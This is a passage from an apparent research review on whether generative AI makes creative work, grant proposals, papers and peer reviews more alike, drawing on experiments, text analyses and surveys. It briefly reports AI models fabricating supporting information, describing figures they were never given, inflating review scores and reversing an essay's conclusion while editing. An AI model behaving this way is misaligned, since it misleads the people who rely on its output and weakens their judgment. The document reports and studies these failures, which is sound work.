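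*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people who created something with or without AI. It found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity among works made with AI, which publication bias did not explain. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a pooled effect of d = 0.334. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted work is more similar to the rest of its group than about 63% of unassisted works are to the rest of theirs.

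The effect was stronger for constrained tasks, such as proposing improvements to public transport, than for almost completely open ones, such as listing uses for a paperclip. In *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, Dolan (2026) suggests that people rely more on a model's predictable suggestions when they need to solve a defined problem. Choosing a research question within a field is also a constrained task, so the stronger effect may be more relevant to researchers.

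De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that people's work remains more uniform on new tasks after they stop using AI, and that the effect occurs outside laboratories. Both findings are tentative because few studies contributed to them.

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) shows why the kind of help matters for such lasting effects. The researchers asked 460 people in Britain and the United States to think of creative uses for three objects, such as a tire or a shoe. For each object, one group saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, another saw seven strategies for finding ideas, based on a well-known brainstorming method, and a control group saw nothing. Everyone then played the game Snake for a minute before thinking of uses for a new object without help.

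While they had help, people who saw ready-made ideas produced ideas no more alike than the control group's, and they showed no clear loss of originality afterwards. This is surprising, because one would expect ready-made ideas to cause the most convergence. These people may have preferred their own ideas. In the final round, people who had seen the strategies produced ideas that were less original than the control group's and more similar to one another. A shared way of thinking apparently carried over to a new object more easily than ideas about an earlier object did.

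In a second experiment, 640 people looked for a word that connects three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". Some received guidance from the model, but no answers. When they later worked unaided, their success rate was about 11 percentage points lower than that of people who had received no help.

These results count against the idea that a model protects independent thinking if it coaches people without giving them answers. But the delay was only a minute, and no group received strategies written by a person. A teacher who gave everyone the same handout might have made their ideas just as similar.

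### When wording and ideas move apart

In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues looked for homogenization in writing that mattered to its authors. They compared personal statements from 372,793 university applicants, some written before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and some after. These were natural experiments, in which researchers study the effects of an event they did not arrange. An earlier abstract, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, reports that the essays came from four American universities.

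After the release, applicants used more varied words, but the sentences within each essay became more alike in meaning, as did whole essays by different applicants. Readers still rated the later essays as more creative. Moon and colleagues attribute this to the richer vocabulary, which outweighed the narrower ideas even when raters considered many essays together. If reviewers judge research proposals the same way, they may not notice that the proposals are becoming more alike.

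The comparison does not identify which applicants used AI, and other things changed over the same years. *Impersonal Statements*, an earlier version with over 160,000 essays, reports checks that ruled out existing trends and the pandemic as explanations. The US Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions may also have changed what applicants wrote about, which is a particular concern because the shifts were largest among minority applicants. Moon and colleagues also ran three controlled experiments, which confirmed that using AI can produce the same pattern. AI use is therefore a likely cause of the trend, but how much of the trend it explains is less certain.

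Burtch found nearly the opposite pattern in computer code. He analysed 61,565 submissions to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. Code makes it easier to separate wording from ideas, because two programs can use the same method with different variable names. From 2019 to mid-2026, submissions to the same contest became more alike in their wording, but Burtch found no such trend in their approach.

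The clearest change was in the choice of seed, a number programmers often set to make a program's random steps repeatable. Almost any number will do, but many choose 42, a reference to a joke in a comic novel. Among submissions that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 91.9% in May 2026.

Burtch argues that competitors tell an assistant which method they want but leave routine details to it, so only the details become more alike. This could also explain the admissions essays if applicants left more of the content to ChatGPT. If so, a researcher who asks a model to tidy her argument would end up with more standard prose, but the argument itself might become more standard if she asks the model to supply it.

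Kaggle may also be an unusually favourable case, because its public rankings reward people for finding something their rivals have missed. The evidence on approach is also somewhat mixed, since submissions were slightly more similar in approach in contests where more of the code comments looked AI-written. That association was only about half as large as the one for wording.

### Why different models give similar answers

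Models learn to predict text, so they tend to favour ideas and phrases that are common in their training data. Companies train their models on overlapping collections of text, much of it from the internet, so the same ideas tend to be common in each model's training data. Developers then have people rate the models' answers and adjust the models towards answers that score well. Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that this further training makes models more helpful but reduces variety in how they express things.

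Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found a possible reason why preference training has this effect. They had 25 people judge each of many answers. Automatic scoring systems, including the kind developers use in training, matched human ratings less well when people's tastes differed. A system with this weakness may not reward an unusual answer that some people would love.

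In the main part of their study, Jiang and colleagues measured how similar models' answers are. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to advertise a phone case, OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Chinese model from DeepSeek both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data and training on text from other models may be causes, but companies disclose too little about their training to settle the question.

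Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores exaggerate the problem. For reference, Jiang and colleagues had given the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. But answers to the same request are more similar than that even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief typically have a similarity of about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how they identified different ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8, so some convergence remains after this correction.

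Direct counts of ideas are easier to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and had another model label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. About 80% mentioned a river. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. They ran a small online pilot to find out whether people would give more varied answers, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that most were AI-generated.

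Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett did make such a comparison, on other tasks. According to Dolan, they gave the same tests of verbal creativity to 22 models and 102 people. A typical model did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but the models' answers were significantly more alike than the people's. Switching to another company's model may therefore give a researcher less of a second opinion than asking a colleague would.

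### Conditions that preserve variety

Simple changes to a prompt can help make a model's answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried instructions such as asking a model to consider what most models would say and then do something different. Among answers they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. If two people each received one of these answers at random, the chance that both got the most common idea would fall from 23% to 12%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and about twice as many answers were impossible to classify, so part of the gain may be only in wording.

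*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods for generating ideas for products that college students might buy for under $50. AI-generated ideas were seven times as likely as students' own to rank in the top tenth for customers' intention to buy, but they were less varied. Newer models produced more varied ideas than older ones, but still less varied than people's. Several methods closed most of the remaining gap, including combining ideas from different companies' models, having a model work through the task in steps, and assigning it random characters or design constraints.

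Generating more ideas also helped. As Terwiesch and colleagues increased the number from 100 to 1,000, the ideas covered more of the range that people had explored, although some parts remained hard for the models to reach. A company can sort through a thousand product ideas, but a researcher who asks for promising topics probably reads only the first few.

Sourati and colleagues doubt that assigned characters add real variety. They cite research in which models playing members of a social group produced stereotypes, and admissions essays written entirely by AI remained similar despite such prompts. Coordination is also difficult, because a researcher who chooses a character for her own prompts makes the group more varied only if her colleagues choose different ones. In the story experiment, by contrast, Wan and Kalman gave writers random plots from ten different characters.

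In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became more varied after a model asked questions about their first attempts instead of making suggestions. Suggestions tended to narrow the ideas when people were looking for uses for an object, but not when they were inventing products. The meta-analysis would predict the reverse, since inventing a product is the more constrained task. The paper's explanation is that inventors first have to find a real need, so a suggestion gives them something to build on. Coaching did harm in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, probably because it gave everyone the same list of strategies, whereas a question about a person's own idea leads different people in different directions.

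Very little of this evidence concerns research ideas. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It describes giving a small Claude model the biographies and publication titles of 24 AI researchers and having it propose one research direction for each. Twenty researchers received a direction that nobody else got. The other four formed two pairs, each with nearly identical suggestions, and all four suggestions concerned measuring uncertainty in clinical image analysis, a popular theme. Only eight of the 24 researchers worked in medical AI, so up to half of those eight may have been given the same topic.

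Xu and colleagues tried a method with 95 researchers that gave the model a more detailed profile of each person and had it propose several directions. The method then avoided directions too similar to those already selected for others. The average similarity between a suggestion and its closest match fell from 0.70 to 0.61. Suggestions written for one researcher fitted others noticeably worse, so handing out more varied topics at random would not work as well.

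A model judged how well the suggestions fitted, and no researcher took part, so the results only concern what a model proposes. Researchers may reject its most obvious suggestions, or they may accept them more readily than people accepted uses for a shoe, because a popular theme in a field usually comes with data, funding and an audience.

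## Grants, papers and peer reviews since chatbots arrived

The people who write grant proposals, papers and peer reviews are working researchers with money or reputation at stake, unlike the volunteers in most experiments on variety. Many of their texts predate ChatGPT, which allows comparisons between writing from before and after its release. But nobody assigned AI to these researchers at random, and few said whether they had used it, so most studies have to infer AI use from the text.

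### Estimating AI use from text

One method estimates how much of a large collection of text came from a language model, without deciding who wrote each sentence. It works because models use some words more often than people do. Suppose "crucial" appears in 1% of sentences that people wrote before ChatGPT, and in 5% of sentences that a model has rewritten. If it appears in 2% of the sentences in a newer collection, about a quarter of them probably came from a model, because a mix of three quarters human and one quarter AI text would contain the word at that rate. Real estimates combine many words and choose the share that best fits them all. Other detectors learn from examples of human and AI writing, then label each text separately.

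Randomly mislabelling texts as human-written or AI-written makes real differences between the two groups look smaller. If scores in AI-written reviews were really 0.4 points higher than in human ones, and a tenth of each group had the wrong label, the measured gap would be only 0.32 points. False alarms matter most when AI use is rare. If 20 of 1,000 texts are AI-written, a detector that finds all 20 but also flags 1% of the human texts will flag about 30 texts, a third of them human-written.

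Systematic errors are worse because they can produce a false finding. If a detector tends to mistake conventional prose for AI writing, measured AI use will correlate with conventional ideas even in a field where nobody uses AI.

Even a perfect detector would only identify whether a person or a model wrote the words. It would classify a researcher as a heavy AI user if she worked out an argument alone and had a model write it up, but would find no AI use if she took her central idea from a model and wrote every sentence herself.

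### Grant proposals that resemble last year's awards

In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined applications to two US government agencies, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other sciences. Studies of grants usually cover only funded applications, because rejected ones are confidential. The researchers obtained every proposal that two large research universities submitted for grants starting between 2021 and 2025, about 1,600 to NSF and 4,100 to NIH. They added the public abstracts of about 57,000 NSF and 74,000 NIH awards from the same years.

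They estimated AI use from word frequencies. To learn how a model writes about research, they had GPT-3.5 condense abstracts from 2021 into bullet points and then expand those points again. The estimated share of AI-modified sentences barely changed until late 2022, then rose sharply. Among grants starting in 2023 or later, many abstracts had a share near zero and many others had a share of around 10% to 15%, with fewer in between.

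Qian and colleagues measured each abstract's semantic distinctiveness, meaning its average distance in content from all the abstracts the same agency had funded a year earlier, and ranked the abstracts within each year from 0 to 100. In both agencies' proposals and awards, abstracts with more signs of AI were less distinctive. Among awards, abstracts at the 75th percentile of AI use scored about five points lower at NSF and four points lower at NIH than those at the 25th percentile.

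This is a small change for a single grant, such as from the 50th percentile to the 45th. The ranking shows that grants with more signs of AI were closer to recent awards than other grants from the same year were, but it cannot show whether an agency's awards as a whole became more alike, because the average rank is always about 50.

At NIH, the same increase in AI use was associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher and about 5% more papers from funded projects. The number of papers among the 5% most cited in their field did not rise significantly. At NSF, AI use was not significantly associated with funding or papers.

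It is too early to conclude from the result on highly cited papers that AI-assisted grants lead to less important research. Qian and colleagues counted papers and citations up to November 2025 for grants that had started in 2023 or 2024. Some of those papers probably reported work that began before the grant, and influential papers can take years to gain recognition.

The NIH advantages also depend on the method of comparison. In their main analysis, Qian and colleagues compared each investigator's grants only with other grants by the same person. When they compared different people in the same field and year, applications with more AI were not significantly more likely to succeed, and awards with more AI did not lead to significantly more papers. Perhaps the heaviest users of AI are less successful for other reasons, which would hide a real benefit in comparisons between people. But the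 benefit estimated by comparing each person's own grants comes entirely from researchers who had several grants or proposals with different amounts of AI.

The contrast between the agencies is better established for papers than for funding. The sample of NSF proposals was small, and the margin of error around its result includes an advantage as large as the one at NIH. The gap in papers is harder to attribute to chance. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026) reports that both differences persisted within biomedical research, which both agencies fund, so the agencies' different subjects probably don't explain them.

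### Cautious applicants, conforming reviewers or polished prose

Comparing each investigator only with herself more than doubled the drop in distinctiveness in the NIH proposals and hardly changed it in the NSF ones. This is fairly strong evidence that the drop doesn't arise just because more cautious, conventional researchers use AI more, since in that case it should have shrunk. But the same person may use AI differently for different projects. She might let a model draft a routine follow-up study and write her most unusual proposal herself, and comparing her proposals with each other would not show whether AI made her idea safer or she used AI because the idea was already safe.

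The drop appeared among all submissions, including rejected ones, so reviewers' preference for familiar ideas cannot have caused it. That preference could explain the funding advantage, though. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian suggests that NIH reviewers may reward incremental projects that yield several papers, and that AI may help proposals fit this pattern, but he calls this speculation. Clearer writing might also persuade reviewers. Comparing equally distinctive proposals that differ in AI use would help to separate the two explanations, because any remaining advantage could not come from being less distinctive.

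Another possibility is that a researcher polishes a rejected application with a model before resubmitting it, and the new version succeeds because it answers the reviewers' objections.

The hardest explanation to rule out is that AI makes abstracts sound alike while the projects remain as varied as before. The program that Qian and colleagues used to measure distance was trained partly on which papers cite each other, so it should respond more to topic than to style. But it still works from the abstract's wording, so if a model replaces an applicant's unusual description of her method with a standard phrase, the program may score an original project as ordinary.

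The detector could add to this problem, since an abstract written in standard vocabulary may look more AI-written and less distinctive. Qian and colleagues got almost the same estimates of AI use after removing 139 promotional words from their analysis, but this check covered only one kind of vocabulary.

Two checks would be more informative. The first would measure the distinctiveness of the 2021 abstracts before and after GPT-3.5 rewrote them. The research is the same in both versions, so any drop would have to come from the rewriting. The second would repeat the main analysis on grants that started in 2022, which applicants wrote before ChatGPT existed. Any link there between "AI use" and distinctiveness would mostly reflect the detector's errors.

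So far, there is stronger evidence that chatbots affect how researchers present projects than that they affect which projects researchers choose. Presentation still matters, because reviewers may reject an original idea, or fund it for the wrong reasons, if its description makes it look like earlier work.

### A narrower range of topics, mostly without chatbots

Hao, Xu and colleagues measured topics on a much larger scale in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. Abdulhai and colleagues cite it as a finding about the use of language models in science, but most of the AI it covers is older and does not write text.

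Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a program to find papers that used AI as a research method, based on their titles and abstracts, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75%. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and convolutional neural networks, which often analyse images. Language models became common only in the last few years of the data. The study counts a biologist who used machine learning to classify cells in 2012 as an AI user, but not one who had ChatGPT draft an entire paper, unless the title or abstract suggests that she used AI.

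Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may have been more likely to adopt AI, which would explain part of these gaps. The researchers still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

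To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field. They represented each paper as a vector and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its farthest paper. This distance was typically 4.63% shorter for AI papers, and it was shorter in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI study were also 22% less likely to cite each other, which Hao and colleagues interpret as many researchers working on the same popular problem with little exchange between them.

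Abundant data seems to be the main reason for the concentration. AI spread most in areas with plenty of data, and its spread had almost no relation to a topic's popularity or funding. This fits Messeri and Crockett's prediction that research will shift towards questions that suit AI tools.

Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with all other papers. Papers that share any method, such as electron microscopy, would probably cover less ground than the rest, so the narrower range of AI papers does not show that scientists abandoned other topics. Errors in identifying AI papers could also matter, because those papers are so rare. If the program wrongly flagged one ordinary paper in a thousand, about 41,000 of the 310,957 papers it identified as AI papers would be mistakes. Its labels matched experts' labels well on a test sample, but a small test cannot easily measure an error rate that low.

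Drafting with a chatbot does not require a large dataset, so it may affect the choice of topics differently. Hao and colleagues found similar patterns in papers published since 2023, but they call that analysis preliminary, and it also counts AI that researchers mention as part of their methods. The study is good evidence that a research tool can benefit individual scientists while its users concentrate on similar topics, but it is weak evidence about summaries, notes and drafts.

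### Less variety in style

The clearest changes since ChatGPT's release are in how people write. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, analysed more than 880,000 texts for a study that appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. They tracked how much writing complexity varied in about 80,000 computer science abstracts, 380,000 local news articles and 318,000 Reddit stories.

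Variance fell after ChatGPT's release in all three collections. In the abstracts, it had been falling since at least 2018, but it fell nearly three times as fast after the release. It did not drop suddenly in the month of the release, which is consistent with researchers adopting the tool gradually. For abstracts and stories, but not news, changes in the share of text that a detector attributed to AI helped predict later changes in variance. This timing makes AI a likely cause, but it does not rule out other gradual changes, such as more authors learning to write from the same guides.

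Sourati and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which three models polished 1,000 abstracts and 1,000 stories that people had written before ChatGPT. In most cases the variance fell significantly, by between 21% and 50%. In one exception, abstracts varied slightly more after Meta's Llama 3 corrected their grammar, though the increase could be due to chance. Across all the kinds of text tested, 87% of the rewritten versions had a similarity above 0.95 to the originals, and Sourati and colleagues conclude that the models preserved the core content.

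If the content of papers survives AI editing, a field's papers can come to sound alike without its researchers agreeing more. Burtch found a similar pattern in Kaggle code, which converged in wording but not in approach. But an edited text can have a high similarity score even if its conclusion has been reversed. Claude Haiku introduced such a reversal into a student's essay on self-driving cars.

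Sourati and colleagues trained programs to infer authors' political party from their writing. After a language model polished the texts, the programs were more likely to mistake Republicans for Democrats, although the authors' politics had not changed. Changes in style are therefore an unreliable guide to changes in judgment. Measuring judgment requires a record of what people concluded and why.

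### Peer reviews as records of judgment

A peer review records a researcher's judgment as a score and the reasons for it. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, publishes its reviews, so outsiders can study them.

Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, classified 15,899 reviews for the 2026 conference as entirely AI-written. More than half of all reviews showed at least some AI involvement. Emi works for Pangram, which sells the detector used in the analysis. When the company tested it on reviews from 2022, the detector labelled about one in 10,000 as heavily AI-edited and none as fully AI-generated. At one in 10,000, the 2026 reviews would include about eight false alarms.

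ICLR is more cautious, calling the accuracy of such detectors "far from perfect" in its retrospective on the 2026 reviews. The organizers alerted senior reviewers only when two detectors both labelled a review as fully AI-written. Even if every label is right, some of the 21% may contain a person's own judgment, because a reviewer could read a paper, decide what is wrong with it and have a model write the whole review from her notes.

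Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether human and AI-generated reviews differ in their judgments. They compared reviews of about 9,000 papers that each had at least one of both kinds, according to Pangram's labels. Since both groups of reviews covered the same papers, differences in the papers' quality cannot explain the results.

The average score was 4.43 in the AI reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. The study's abstract describes this as "a full point higher", but the gap is 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. A paper usually has four reviews, so one AI review would raise its average by less than 0.08. That could change the decision on a borderline paper but would hardly affect most others.

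The reviews differed more in their criteria. Human reviews were 32% more likely than AI reviews to praise a paper's clarity, 58% more likely to criticize its clarity, and 32% more likely to comment on the research's relevance. AI reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility (whether others could repeat the work) and 84% more likely to mention whether a method would scale to larger problems. The AI model GPT-4o extracted these criteria from the reviews, so some of the difference may come from how it processes AI prose.

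Emi also found that scores rose with the amount of AI in a review, and argues that reviewers must be handing over their judgment as well as their writing. If they used AI only to express their own opinions, scores should not depend on how much they used it. The different criteria support this argument, because help with wording should not make reviewers care less about relevance.

But reviewers who have a model write the whole review may also be in a hurry or unfamiliar with the subject, and so might give more generous scores and say less about relevance even without AI. Comparing reviewers' AI-written reviews with the ones they wrote themselves would help to settle this, and is feasible because the average ICLR reviewer wrote about four reviews. Until someone does this, the evidence suggests that at least some reviewers delegated their judgment, but doesn't show how many.

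### When two reviews share a source

Conferences ask several people to review each paper because one reviewer may notice what another misses. If AI reviews were spread randomly at the 2026 rate, about a fifth of papers with four reviews would have at least two AI reviews. A senior reviewer who sees AI reviews agree may count them as separate opinions.

In a simulation with 60 ICLR papers, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811 when written by humans and 0.882 when written by AI. Part of this gap probably comes from format and stock phrases rather than shared opinions about the paper, because AI reviews of different papers also resembled one another closely.

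A single AI review may do less harm to variety. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites a study in which 39% of GPT-4's comments on ICLR papers overlapped with points a human reviewer had made, about the same as between two human reviewers. An AI review might therefore add as much to three human reviews as a fourth person would. A second review from the same model would probably add much less.

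The harm from this overlap depends on what the models miss. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers failed to detect errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been given. If several reviewers of a paper rely on models with these weaknesses, they could all miss the same error.

Yet the organizers of another large AI conference, AAAI, had more success with a system that could also run code and search the web. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that respondents to a survey about the pilot preferred its reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey was optional, and respondents may have rated a review as accurate without checking whether it missed errors in the paper. Still, the survey drew 5,834 responses, enough to suggest that AI reviews have some use.

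The AAAI system had difficulty judging which problems mattered most. This fits the finding that AI reviews at ICLR contained less about relevance. Models may already be useful for checking technical details, but a conference that relied on them heavily would become worse at judging whether a technically sound paper is worth publishing.

### A trial of AI feedback to reviewers

AI can also help reviewers without writing their reviews. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial at ICLR 2025, which had 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). About an hour after reviewers submitted their reviews, a system built on Anthropic's Claude sent private comments on roughly half of the reviews, chosen at random. The comments pointed out vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The system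 did not receive the reviewers' scores, and Thakkar and colleagues designed it not to suggest new criticisms.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. In a blind comparison, researchers judged the revised reviews clearer and more informative. Reviewers in the feedback group also had longer discussions with the papers' authors and were more likely to change their scores after the authors replied.

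The revised reviews grew by 80 words on average, but reviewers chose whether to revise, and early submitters revised more often. The fairer comparison includes everyone the researchers selected for feedback, whether or not they revised. Their reviews grew by only about 14 words more than the control group's. Longer, more specific reviews are not necessarily more accurate, and thousands of reviewers following one system's advice could start to write alike.

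Even so, this trial is stronger evidence about experts than most experiments on AI and judgment, because its participants were evaluating real papers in their own field. The reviewers also made the first judgment themselves, choosing their scores and criticisms before the system commented.

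## Surveys and first-hand accounts

Grant proposals and peer reviews record what researchers wrote, but not how much thought went into it. A reviewer who leaves a model's text unchanged may have weighed every sentence or skimmed the page. Surveys can ask researchers about this directly, and personal accounts can describe it, although people don't always report their own thinking accurately.

### Less effort, and a little more checking

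Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly to describe real tasks they had used it for. The participants came from many occupations, most often computing, media and office administration, and more than 70% were under 35. For each of the 936 tasks they described, they reported whether they had thought critically, how confident they were in the AI and in themselves, and whether the AI had changed the effort involved.

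Participants reported thinking critically in 59% of the tasks. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds of reporting it, equivalent to a drop from a 60% chance to 43%. An extra point of self-confidence was associated with a rise from 60% to about 66%. Participants' general trust in AI made no clear difference once the analysis included their confidence in it for the particular task.

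Lee and colleagues conclude that effort moved from producing work to checking it. One lawyer found that ChatGPT tended to make up information to support his argument, so he spent time verifying it by hand. But their conclusion comes mainly from written comments, and participants' ratings support it only partly. For five kinds of thinking, such as recalling facts and combining ideas, people reported less effort with AI in 69% to 79% of cases. For evaluation, they reported less effort in 55% of cases and more in 16%. The effort spent on checking seems to have fallen less than other effort, but for most tasks it did not increase.

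Some participants said they did not think critically because they trusted the AI or lacked time. Another 58 said they had difficulty checking its answers, often because they did not know the subject well enough. Researchers who use a model to read outside their specialty face the same difficulty.

### A correlation of uncertain size

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in Britain and found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. Nearly half of the respondents had doctorates, which makes the sample closer to researchers than most, but that share is very unusual for a group recruited through social media. The study counts virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as AI tools, so its results are not specific to language models.

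The strength of the association is unclear. One table gives the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.49, and another gives it as −0.68. Squaring these figures shows that the two measures share either 24% or 46% of their variation. A machine-learning model that predicted critical thinking from AI use and other answers explained 37% of the variation, but only about 12% in cross-validation, which tests predictions on people whose data were not used to train the model.

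The tables also have problems. Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaced a table that duplicated another, and states that the conclusions are unaffected. However, the table Gerlich cites for a significant effect of AI use has rows for education, gender, occupation and age, but not for AI use. The direction of the association is therefore more credible than any figure for its size.

### What these answers cannot show

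Neither survey establishes that AI use reduces critical thinking. People who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more. In Gerlich's sample, younger people used AI more and scored lower on critical thinking, so some of the association may come from age or experience. Gerlich calculates that cognitive offloading accounts for about 60% of the association, but the calculation assumes that AI use comes before offloading and offloading before weaker thinking, and a survey that measures everything at once cannot test that order.

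Task difficulty could explain much of the result in the study by Lee and colleagues. Someone who asks ChatGPT to fix her spelling has good reason to trust it and little reason to think hard. If she asks it for a legal argument, she may trust it less and check it more. Confidence in the AI would then be associated with less critical thinking even if it did not cause it. Lee and colleagues did not measure difficulty, and they state that their analysis does not establish causation. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), a synthesis of a research workshop, describes causal tests as ongoing work.

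Self-reports can also be inaccurate. Lee and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes confused finding a task easier with thinking less critically about it, often when they liked the output. Someone who overlooks an error can't report it, while an expert who finds five may remember the task as hard work. Reported effort therefore depends partly on how many errors people notice. In the opinion experiments, most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them, although their views had shifted.

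Tests of ability avoid some of these problems, but *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) points out that the usual ones predate AI and do not cover tasks such as judging a fluent but inaccurate answer. Surveys of scientists also rely on respondents' impressions of their own work, including the reports in Google's survey of both safer questions and more insights from other fields.

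### Engineers who supervise a model

The staff of an AI company resemble alignment researchers more than either of these samples does. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). Respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive. But more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

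Staff mostly delegated tasks that were dull, self-contained or easy to verify, and kept high-level design for themselves, but the range of tasks they delegated was growing. One engineer compared the change to using Google Maps only for unfamiliar routes at first, and now following its directions without question even on the daily commute. Logs of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, show a similar trend. Within six months, the number of actions Claude typically took before it needed human input rose from about 10 to about 20.

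Some staff worried about losing the skills they needed to supervise Claude. A security engineer described a proposed solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", a problem only someone with experience would have recognized. Engineers who stop doing the work that gives them this experience will become worse at catching such proposals. Consistent with this worry, engineers in Anthropic's randomized trial who had used an assistant did worse on questions about finding errors.

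Staff also asked Claude questions they would once have asked colleagues. Some reported fewer chances for mentoring and collaboration as a result. Asking Claude instead of colleagues could also make a team's errors more alike, because everyone may get the same wrong answer.

The study is better evidence of what staff worried about than of what happened to their skills, which nobody tested. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire behind the study, asked employees for their names, so they may have hesitated to criticize their employer's product. It also asked them to recall their AI use from a year before. Anthropic cites research by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up. The most capable models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, and staff may delegate far more to current ones.

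### Writing to find out what one thinks

Grunewald (2026) argues in *Why You Should Almost Never Use AI to Write Anything Substantive* that researchers work out what they believe partly by writing it down. The essay quotes the editor Clara Collier, who may struggle with a transition between two points, then realize that it fails because the points do not belong together. A model given the same outline will write the transition without checking whether the outline is bad, so she will not run into the difficulty that would have alerted her. The researcher reviewing blood-pressure drugs might have a similar realization when she tries to explain why four of her papers agree so closely.

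The editor Justis Mills made a related argument on the discussion forum LessWrong, which Stafiniak (2026) summarizes and replies to in *In Defense of Writing With an LLM*. Mills argued that readers have long treated clear prose as a sign of clear thinking, because muddled ideas are hard to write up clearly. A model can write clearly about a muddled idea, so clear prose no longer shows that the thinking behind it is clear.

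Mills and Grunewald object to having AI produce the text, but not to AI in general. Mills would use it to find sources and check a draft, and Grunewald also accepts line edits if a person approves each one.

Critics' impressions of AI prose are biased because readers can only count the AI-written texts they recognize, and these are probably the worse ones. If a good paper written with a model passes as human work, it does not change their opinion. Fair evidence about quality would have to come from readers who do not know which texts were written with AI.

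### A paragraph about chip smuggling

Grunewald's main example is a paragraph he asked Claude Fable 5 to write to introduce the problem of AI chip smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Grunewald published a report on the smuggling in 2023. The paragraph reads well, but he objected to something in nearly every sentence.

| What Claude wrote | Grunewald's objection |
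|---|---|
| Export controls are "only as strong as their enforcement" | This is either obvious or empty |
| Chips are "compact", which helps smugglers | Smugglers usually move bulky servers, and relabel them instead of hiding them |
| "Sprawling global supply chains" make smuggling feasible | This could mean several things, not all of them true |
| Estimates run from tens of thousands of chips a year to over a hundred thousand | The low estimates are almost certainly wrong, and the text gives no year |
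| Even the low estimate is enough computing power "to matter" | In some sense a single chip matters |
| The enforcement agency's budget suits "a far smaller problem" | The budget is known, so the text should give it |

Some of these faults are more serious than others. Several are just vague wording that an editor could fix in a minute. The remark about compact chips could suggest the wrong remedy, such as searching for hidden goods, although Claude's next sentence mentions falsified paperwork.

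The range of estimates is more worrying because readers may repeat it. Grunewald suspects that Claude's training data included his 2023 report, which probably underestimated future smuggling by a factor of ten. If so, his outdated forecast could reach everyone who asks Claude about smuggling. Several authors might then give the same low figure and appear to confirm one another.

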